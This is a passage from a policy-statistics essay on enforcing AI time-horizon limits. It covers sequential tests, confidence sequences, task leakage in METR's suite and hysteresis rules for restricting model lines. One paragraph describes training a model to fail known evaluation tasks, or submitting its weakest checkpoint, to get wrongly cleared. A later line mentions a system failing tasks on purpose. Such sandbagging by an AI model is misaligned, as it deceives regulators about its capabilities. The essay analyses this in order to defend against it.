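Here *v* is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks, and *q* is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. More attempts shrink only the second term. In their numerical example, they drew success probabilities for 20 tasks evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 attempts at each. The correct standard error was 0.073, but treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 0.025, which is too small by a factor of 2.9. If a regulator aiming for a 2.5% false clearance rate underestimated the standard error by that much, the rate would be about 25%.

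The effect on long tasks depends on how often a system's attempts at the same task agree. As noted earlier, on tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a system does the same on 8-hour tasks, with a 50% chance of passing each attempt at a mixed task. Its 248 attempts would then give about as much information as 44 single attempts at different tasks, and unlimited attempts at the same tasks would give only as much as about 47. A regulator who counted all 248 as independent would clear a system at the limit about 20% of the time.

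Milletarì and Kundu assume that the tasks are independent draws from one population, and caution that related tasks may need a different model. METR's suite has about 80 families of similar tasks, so 122 tasks could provide less evidence than the calculation implies if many came from the same families.

### Error spending

Wald's test checks the results after every task, whereas a regulator would probably review them in batches. By the late 1970s, statisticians had methods for batched reviews, but these methods required the number of reviews to be set in advance. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes how this requirement caused trouble in a 3,837-patient trial of a heart drug. The trial stopped almost a year early, after the sixth of seven planned reviews, when the test statistic reached 2.82, above the stopping boundary of 2.23. Critics pointed out that the reviews had followed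 the calendar, whereas the method assumed equal amounts of new data between reviews. They also asked what would have happened if the monitoring board had added a meeting.

Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, gave a method that lets the number and timing of reviews change during a trial. The investigator chooses a function that sets how much of the total error rate may be used by the time a given fraction of the data is in. Each review's boundary uses the amount that has become available since the last review.

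The table shows the largest number of passes that would still clear a system under two of the older boundaries, which common spending functions closely reproduce. The test has up to 200 tasks of 8 hours each and a total false clearance rate of 2.5%. The calculation uses a normal approximation.

| Tasks so far | O'Brien–Fleming boundary | Pocock boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 12 |
| 80 | 25 | 29 |
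| 120 | 45 | 46 |
| 160 | 65 | 64 |
| 200 | 85 | 82 |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes early clearance very hard, but at the end it is almost as lenient as a test without interim reviews, which would allow 86 passes. The Pocock boundary makes early clearance easier but is stricter at the end. For a legal limit, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary seems the better choice, because a regulator should rarely clear a system on 40 tasks when 200 are available.

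A regulator could still abuse the flexibility by scheduling a review whenever the results look promising. According to DeMets and Lan, such abuse can at worst double the error rate, but the effect is small with the usual spending functions.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to AI evaluation, using the Pocock boundary. On a leaderboard of 206 models that handle images and text, stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. One of the paper's stopping rules ends a test once there is enough confidence that the model's score is above or below a threshold, which is what a horizon limit needs. But the saving wouldn't carry over to METR's suite, because the paper's default settings start with a sample of 600 questions, more than twice as many as METR has tasks, and assume independent observations.

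### Confidence sequences

Error spending requires a planned total number of tasks. A regulator who might want to continue beyond it can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a guarantee that covers all of them together:

$$P(\theta \in \mathrm{CI}_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 1-\alpha$$

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the guarantee holds whenever the regulator stops testing, and for whatever reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967 and shows that the intervals can be less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes.

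A confidence sequence twice as wide as an ordinary interval can need four times as many tasks to reach the same precision. For a pass rate near one half, an ordinary interval narrows to 10 percentage points either side at about 96 tasks, while a confidence sequence could need up to 384. Wald's test needs far fewer tasks for the 40% system because it addresses only one question and allows a 20% chance of not clearing the system.

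Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain such guarantees through betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the system is below the limit. Each failure multiplies the money by 1.2 and each pass by 0.8, the same factors as in Wald's ratio. If the system passes exactly half the tasks, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching $40. A regulator who clears a system only when the gambler reaches $40 therefore has a false clearance rate of at most 2.5%, however long the test lasts. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that this bound, Ville's inequality, needs neither a spending schedule nor a planned sample size.

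Researchers have started applying these methods to language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses predictions to choose the next benchmark question and reports a confidence sequence for the model's accuracy. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model's answers until a confidence sequence for its error rate is entirely above or below a limit. The second paper's formula narrows the interval slightly too fast to stay valid indefinitely when the true rate is exactly one half, the rate that matters for a 50% horizon. This probably makes little difference over a few hundred tasks.

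### The Bayesian claim about repeated looks

Many Bayesians would say none of these corrections is necessary. A posterior depends on the prior and the likelihood of the results, and the likelihood is the same whether the regulator stopped as planned or because the result looked good. Rouder made this claim in the title of a 2014 paper, *Optional stopping: No problem for Bayesians*. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) disagreed.

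The claim is true in one sense. If systems' horizons are distributed as the prior describes, at most 2.5% of the systems cleared at a 97.5% posterior probability of being under the limit are actually over it, no matter how often the regulator looked. This is the guarantee of accuracy on average from the earlier discussion of wrong classifications, so it depends on a sound prior. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, similarly reports that Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results, are safe from the effects of early stopping only for certain priors and hypotheses.

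A favourable prior and a free choice of stopping time make each other worse. The table gives the false clearance rate for a system exactly at the 8-hour limit, using the earlier slow-trend prior centred on 195 minutes. The regulator checks either once, at the end of testing, or three times, after each third of the testing.

| | One check | Three checks |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 2.5% | 5% |
| Slow-trend prior | 20% | 41% |

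The prior alone adds about 18 percentage points and the extra checks alone add about 3, but together they add 39. This prior would clear every system before the first task, and early in a test there are few results to outweigh it, so the first check alone clears 31% of systems at the limit.

FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials notes that a trial depends more on its prior when an early interim analysis has only a small effective sample, and recommends that sponsors specify a success criterion for every decision point. It also suggests a sceptical prior to keep the error rate down, since early clearance then takes stronger evidence. For a horizon limit, a sceptical prior would be centred at or above 8 hours, whereas a developer hoping to borrow from a slow trend would want one centred lower.

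### Using a trend to set the bets

The betting method lets a regulator use a trend without increasing false clearances. The gambler can choose any stakes before each task, as long as the game would be fair or unfavourable for a system at or above the limit. If the system is below the limit, a good prediction makes the gambler's money grow faster, and a bad one only slows its growth.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this property for a different purpose, to decide when a language model has produced enough sample answers to settle on one. It first applies Wald's test, which works well in practice even though its error guarantee doesn't hold in that setting. It then replaces the test with bets guided by a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Poor scores can slow the procedure but can't invalidate it. Across five language models,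 the measured error stayed below the chosen level.

The slow trend predicts a horizon of 195 minutes, which implies a pass rate of about 33% on 8-hour tasks. Bets designed for that rate multiply the gambler's money by 1.35 after a failure and 0.65 after a pass. If the prediction is right, the regulator clears the system after about 61 tasks on average, compared with 74 using the bets designed for 40%. If the true rate is 40%, clearance takes over 430 tasks on average with the bets designed for 33%, compared with about 183 with those designed for 40%. With either set of bets, a system at the limit has at most a 2.5% chance of clearance.

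This is consistent with Kopp-Schneider and colleagues' finding that borrowing can't beat the best test with the same error limit, because their finding applies only when a single test is best whatever the true value is. No sequential test is quickest for every pass rate below the limit, so a regulator has to choose which rates to design for, and a trend can inform that choice. Designing for the predicted rates shortens the test for systems that match their prediction and lengthens it for the rest.

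### Reusing one suite

All these methods assume that each new task is a fresh draw. This becomes less true the longer a regulator uses the same suite, because tasks can leak into training data and developers can tune their models to tasks they know about.

Statements and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite: one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 from HCAST (a collection of mainly software tasks), and all five from RE-Bench (a set of machine-learning research problems). The listings include a request that developers not train on them. *How to game the METR plot* adds that descriptions of all the HCAST tasks are public, so a company could buy training data on the same topics. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so passing one or two more of them could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The post doesn't accuse companies of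 doing this for the sake of the chart, and suggests that they train on cybersecurity and machine learning for other reasons.

METR checked for such effects by recalculating horizons without the public tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is below an 8-hour limit. Almost all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. In RE-Bench tasks, a model has to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks of that type. METR therefore thinks the high scores are probably legitimate, and suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

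That reading is plausible, especially since the interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, easily includes both figures. But the check can't separate leakage from real strength, because every RE-Bench task is public, so excluding public tasks removes the whole category. New private tasks of the same type would be a better test. METR also found that 80% horizons fell somewhat for many recent models when it excluded the public tasks, but it did not identify a cause.

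Companies currently benefit from long measured horizons, so leakage and tuning tend to make estimates too high. Under a legal limit, such errors would cause models to be wrongly restricted, so a company trying to stay under the limit would prefer a low score. If it knew the tasks, it could train a model to fail them while leaving its other abilities intact, or submit whichever checkpoint happened to do worst on them. Either would get the model wrongly cleared, and more attempts at the same tasks would only make the regulator more confident in that result.

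Keeping the tasks private helps, but developers can still learn about them from repeated scores. Replacing them is safer but takes far more work. A new set of 122 tasks for each of five releases would come to 610 tasks, or 4,880 hours of human working time. It would take less work to replace some of the tasks at each release and compare results on the old and new ones. If a system did much worse on the old tasks than on new ones of the same type and length, the regulator would have reason to suspect that its developer had trained it to fail the old ones.

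## Stopping classifications from flipping between releases

Replacing tasks between releases makes it harder for developers to learn the test suite, but it can also change the class of an unchanged model. Ordinary test noise also flips the classification between successive models near the limit. A developer may then have to withdraw a product after one release and be free to sell it again after the next, even though the models are about equally capable.

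Regulators in other fields limit such reversals through hysteresis, a rule that requires stronger or longer-lasting evidence to leave a class than to enter it. Hysteresis across successive versions of a model is also a kind of borrowing, because the class of one version affects how the regulator treats the next.

### Why classes flip

Suppose every version in a line has a true horizon of exactly 8 hours, and the regulator restricts any version that tests at 8 hours or more. Each version is then as likely to be restricted as cleared, so the classification can flip between releases even though the true horizon hasn't changed. The stricter rule used so far, which clears a system only if the upper end of its interval is below 8 hours, moves this problem to lines with true horizons near the 230-minute cut-off.

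When a new release is a small variant or a cheaper model, a flip in classification partly reflects a real difference in capability. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4 had a horizon of 86 minutes and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 had 75, a gap of 0.2 doublings. If those were their true horizons and a limit lay halfway between them, then with independent test errors of 0.45 doublings, the regulator would classify both models correctly only about a third of the time. About a sixth of the time, it would restrict Sonnet and clear Opus.

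Changing the task suite can change a model's classification even if the model stays the same. For its January 2026 suite, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, so it would have exceeded a 3-hour limit only on the new suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which means the quantity being estimated also changed slightly.

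A regulator who kept the same hour limit would therefore have tightened the rule without deciding to. Five models released in 2025 have results on both suites, and their horizons were on average 0.30 doublings longer on the new one. To stay equally strict, an 8-hour limit on the old suite would have to become about 9.8 hours on the new one. Because only five models are available for comparison, the 95% range for that figure is roughly 8.2 to 11.8 hours. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, so a register of classes would have mixed results from the two suites.

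The task suite changes often. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the January suite as nearly saturated, and the tasks changed again in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

The method of analysis can change too. In its March 2026 analysis, METR tried 11 other ways of fitting success rates to Opus 4.6's results, and the 50% horizons from reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5. As a simple guard against exaggerated estimates, METR also capped all task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

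### Claude Opus 4.6 and a 12-hour limit

METR first published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra. On 3 March, METR removed the unintended penalty on slopes from its fitting code, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes.

A law restricting every model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours or more would have restricted Opus 4.6 for 11 days, until a correction lowered the estimate to one minute below the threshold. Anthropic hadn't changed the model, and METR hadn't run it on any new tasks. The correction moved the estimate by 0.27 doublings, about half the standard error in the running example.

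A rule based on the upper end of the interval would have kept Opus 4.6 restricted throughout, because the upper end was far above the 12-hour limit before and after the correction. But the correction could still have changed the class of a weaker model whose upper end had been just above the limit.

### Separate entry and exit levels

The most direct form of hysteresis uses two thresholds. Suppose the regulator restricts a model line when a version tests at 8 hours or more, and lifts the restriction only when a later version tests below 4 hours, one doubling lower. A result between 4 and 8 hours leaves the classification unchanged.

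Let *a* be the probability that an unrestricted line enters the restricted class at the next release, and *b* the probability that a restricted line leaves it. If every version has a true horizon of 8 hours and the tests have independent errors of 0.54 doublings, then

$$a = \Phi(0) = 0.5, \qquad b = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{0.54}\right) = 0.032$$

The line moves between two states, and the probability of each move depends only on its present state. Over many releases, moves in the two directions have to balance. If *π<sub>U</sub>* and *π<sub>R</sub>* are the shares of releases at which the line is unrestricted and restricted, this gives

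$$\pi_U\,a = \pi_R\,b, \qquad \pi_R = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \pi_U\,a + \pi_R\,b = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

With a single threshold, *a* and *b* are both one half, so half of all releases change class. The lower exit level reduces the flip rate to 2 × 0.5 × 0.032 / 0.532, or about 6%.

The flips mostly disappear because the line is classed as restricted 94% of the time, which is correct for a system at the limit. But if the regulator kept the exit level at 8 hours and raised the entry level to 16, the flip rate would also be 6%, and the line would be unrestricted 94% of the time. A low flip rate therefore shows only that a rule is stable. A regulator who mainly fears false clearances has to put the gap between the entry and exit levels below the limit.

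The table applies the same formula to other true horizons.

| True horizon | One level at 8 hours: flips / restricted | Exit at 4 hours: flips / restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 6% / 3% | 6% / 6% |
| 5.7 hours | 29% / 18% | 18% / 50% |
| 8 hours | 50% / 50% | 6% / 94% |
| 12 hours | 24% / 86% | 0.3% / 99.8% |

The lower exit level reduces the peak rate of flipping from 50% to 18% and moves the peak to 5.7 hours, halfway between the entry and exit levels measured in doublings.

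All these rates assume independent errors. If versions tested on one suite share 70% of their error variance, a line at the limit flips at 25% of releases with one threshold and at about 1% with two. The shared error stays the same until the regulator replaces the suite. Every line then gets a new shared error at once, so many classes could change on the same day.

### Consecutive results and stronger evidence

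A regulator could instead keep one level and require several results in a row below it before lifting a restriction. For a line at the limit, each result falls below 8 hours with probability one half. If the regulator restricts after one result above the limit and lifts the restriction after *k* consecutive results below it, the flip rate is 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. That is 25% for two results, 12.5% for three, and about 6% for four, which matches the rate from the lower exit level.

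The four-result rule is a slow way to get stability. A line with a true horizon of 4 hours would need 4.3 releases on average to leave the classification, compared with two releases under a 4-hour exit level. A minimum period works like a required number of results only if the regulator gathers new evidence during it, because the horizon of a fixed set of weights, run with the same tools and computing budget, doesn't fall over time.

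The results also have to be comparable, but consecutive releases may not get the same test. In its predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. A regulator could not add such a result to a series of horizon estimates.

The remaining option is to require stronger evidence for lifting a restriction than for imposing one. The regulator might restrict a line as soon as its estimate reaches 8 hours, and lift the restriction only when the upper end of the 95% interval is below 8 hours. With a standard error of 0.54 doublings, this is equivalent to an exit level of 230 minutes, and a line at the 8-hour limit flips at about 5% of releases.

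Here the gap depends on how precise the test is. If a longer test halved the standard error, the exit level would rise from 230 minutes to about 330 minutes, so a developer with a truly weaker model could get the classification lifted by paying for more tasks. A fixed exit level offers no such incentive, but it is easier to write into a statute and avoids disputes over how to calculate the interval.

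### What stability costs

Setting the exit threshold below the entry threshold keeps a system that the regulator has wrongly restricted in the class for longer. Suppose a model line has a true horizon of 5.7 hours and enters the class because one version tested too high. It leaves after 1.2 releases on average if a single 8-hour threshold governs both entry and exit, but after 5.6 releases if the exit threshold is 4 hours.

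Hysteresis can also give two models with the same test result different classifications. If two companies' new models both test at 6 hours, the one with a restricted predecessor stays restricted and the other is unrestricted. The second company may just have been luckier in an earlier test. The regulator can defend the difference as necessary for stability, but it can't claim that the latest evidence about the two models differs.

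A lower exit level also doesn't prevent errors on the first version of a line when that version is near the limit. If entry is set at a measured 8 hours, half of new systems with a true horizon of 8 hours escape restriction. Holding that share to 2.5% would require an entry level of 230 minutes, and an exit level one doubling below that would be 115 minutes, which would keep many harmless systems restricted. A regulator who wants strict error control might do better with a single cut-off at 230 minutes. Lines with true horizons near that cut-off would still flip, but because they are well below the 8-hour limit, the flips would inconvenience developers without clearing a dangerous system.

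Keeping classifications stable is more dangerous when it delays a restriction than when it delays lifting one. Suppose a regulator applied an 8-hour limit to Anthropic's models, used METR's published estimates, and required two consecutive results above the limit before acting. Opus 4.6 gave the first on 20 February 2026. METR had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, so the regulator would have waited 77 days for the second, which came with Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May.

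At METR's 89-day doubling time, the time horizon of a line of models doubles about 0.9 times in 77 days. If progress is now twice as fast, as METR's November study of Anthropic suggests, the horizon doubles 1.7 times during that delay, which is more than a threefold increase. A regulator should therefore impose restrictions after one sound result and apply any waiting period only to lifting them.

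### Damping the estimate or the rule

The random-walk filter described earlier also reduces flipping, because it moves each estimate only 59% of the way from the old one to the new result. For a line at the limit, however, it lowers the flip rate with a single threshold only from 50% to about 37%, and it understates real jumps. A lower exit level can delay exit from the classification without delaying entry, and the published estimate still measures the latest version.

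Using both the filter and a lower exit level counts earlier results twice. Suppose a model line has a true horizon of 3 hours, its first version is mistakenly measured at 12 hours, and every later test is accurate. With a 4-hour exit level and no filter, the line leaves the class at the next release. With the filter and a single 8-hour threshold, it also leaves at the next release, because the estimate drops to 5.3 hours. With both the filter and the 4-hour exit level, it stays in the class at that release, because 5.3 hours is still above the exit level.

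With both a filter and a gap between the entry and exit levels, the model line stays restricted at 5.3 hours and leaves only after another release, when the estimate reaches 3.8. The mistaken result raised the estimate from 3 hours to 5.3 and also lowered the threshold for being unrestricted from 8 hours to 4. A regulator who uses a filter should set the exit level using the flip rate of the filtered estimates, since a gap chosen for raw results will be too wide. It is simpler to leave the estimate unfiltered and put the damping in the rule, where everyone can see it.

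### How three existing rules handle exit

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Platforms publish their user numbers at least every six months, averaged over the previous six months. The European Commission can designate a platform based on a single published figure, but under Article 33 it can end the designation only after the number has stayed below 45 million for an uninterrupted year. In 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, for this reason.

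This protects users, because a platform can't shed its duties through a brief fall in traffic. Prompt entry also suits time horizons, but the year's wait before exit suits them less. A platform's audience can shrink over a year, whereas a model version's horizon stays the same and its successor will usually be stronger. At a doubling time of 131 days, a model line's horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, so few lines near the frontier would ever qualify to leave the classification.

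The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets different thresholds for entering and leaving its classes of companies that file public reports. A company generally becomes a "large accelerated filer", with the shortest deadlines, when outside investors hold shares worth at least $700 million. Under the SEC's 2020 amendments, it loses that status only when the value falls below $560 million. For the next class down, a company enters at $75 million and leaves below $60 million. These thresholds may have changed since, because the SEC's 2025 rulemaking agenda included simplifying filer status.

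The SEC sets its exit level 20% below its entry level, mainly to protect companies from switching deadlines and audit requirements whenever their share price moves a little. Companies do fall below the exit level, because share prices go down as well as up. A line of models seldom becomes weaker, but its measured horizon can fall by chance, and separate entry and exit levels can stop such a fall from changing its classification. The SEC's gap would be too narrow for this, though. It equals 0.32 doublings, and with a test error of 0.54 doublings, a line at the limit would still flip at 36% of releases.

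The United Nations has separate criteria for entering and leaving its list of least developed countries, which gives access to trade preferences and aid. Every three years, a UN committee reviews countries' income, human assets (health and education), and economic and environmental vulnerability. A country has to meet all three criteria to join. To leave, it normally has to pass two of the three graduation thresholds at two consecutive reviews. At the 2024 review, the income limit for joining was an average of $1,088 per person, and the graduation threshold was $1,306. A country can also qualify to leave through a much higher income alone. Countries that qualify then have a preparation period, normally three years.

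These conditions protect poor countries from losing support after a few good years. Incomes mostly rise, as time horizons do, but a rising income takes a country off the list, while a rising horizon puts a model into the restricted class. A horizon regulator that copied the UN rule would wait for two results above a higher level and then allow a transition period before restricting anything. The UN accepts that delay because it costs some extra aid. With horizons, the delay would expose the public to risk from systems that had already passed the limit.

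### Version, model line or developer

The three rules also classify entities that persist between reviews while their measured values change, such as platforms, companies and countries. A model version, however, keeps the same weights and roughly the same horizon, and its successor is a new system.

If the regulator assigns a class to each version, as defined by its weights, tools and computing budget, it classifies each system on its own results, and no one has to decide which models belong together. But every release then starts without a class, so hysteresis can't prevent flips between releases. It can apply only when the regulator tests the same version again, and in that case combining all the results into one estimate is a better remedy.

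Attaching the class to a model line lets hysteresis apply from one release to the next, but developers choose the names that determine which models belong to the line. A company could take its next model out of a restricted line by giving it a new name, or a small, cheap model could inherit a restriction because it shares the family's name. A definition based on shared weights or on training from another model's outputs would be harder to evade, but the regulator would need access to training records to apply it.

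A developer can't escape a company-wide class by renaming a model, and such a class suits duties that concern the company, such as security and reporting. It can also cover models that the company never sells. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's evidence on Anthropic included three internal models stronger than any public one. But restricting all of a developer's products because of its strongest model would be excessive, since a small model may have a horizon of a few minutes.

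It would probably be best to apply the restriction to a single version and use the model line's history to set how much evidence the regulator needs to clear the next one. After restricting one version, the regulator would hold its successors to the exit level, unless a short screen showed that a successor was far weaker. The developer as a whole would have to report new models, including internal ones, so that renaming a model didn't erase the history.

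### What should reopen a class

A developer whose system is restricted has an incentive to seek a review as often as possible, and each new test is another chance of a lucky result. A request to lift the restriction should therefore require new evidence about the system itself, such as a test on enough tasks it hasn't seen before. More attempts at the old tasks shouldn't count, nor should a revised industry trend. A cleared system should be reviewed at any time if evidence suggests it is more capable than its test showed, such as a new tool that lengthens its horizon, signs that it failed tasks on purpose, or success on work far beyond its measured level.

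If the original estimate contained a calculation error, the regulator should recalculate it and repeat the entry decision, even if the margin is one minute. An exit level guards against chance variation in later tests, and it shouldn't keep a system in a class that it entered through a calculation error. For example, under a 12-hour limit with exit at 6 hours, Opus 4.6 would have stayed restricted after METR's March correction lowered its estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, even though the estimate would never have reached 12 hours with the correct code.

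That remedy should cover only errors where the calculation didn't follow its published method. Otherwise, a developer could present any convenient change of method as a correction. The developer would have many options, because METR found that most reasonable changes to its model lower recent 50% horizons.

The regulator could save such improvements, along with new tasks, for scheduled revisions. Before each revision, it would run a group of older models on both versions of the test and publish the results and any adjustment to the limit. Each system would keep its existing class until it had a result under the new method. If that result fell between the entry and exit levels, the class would not change.
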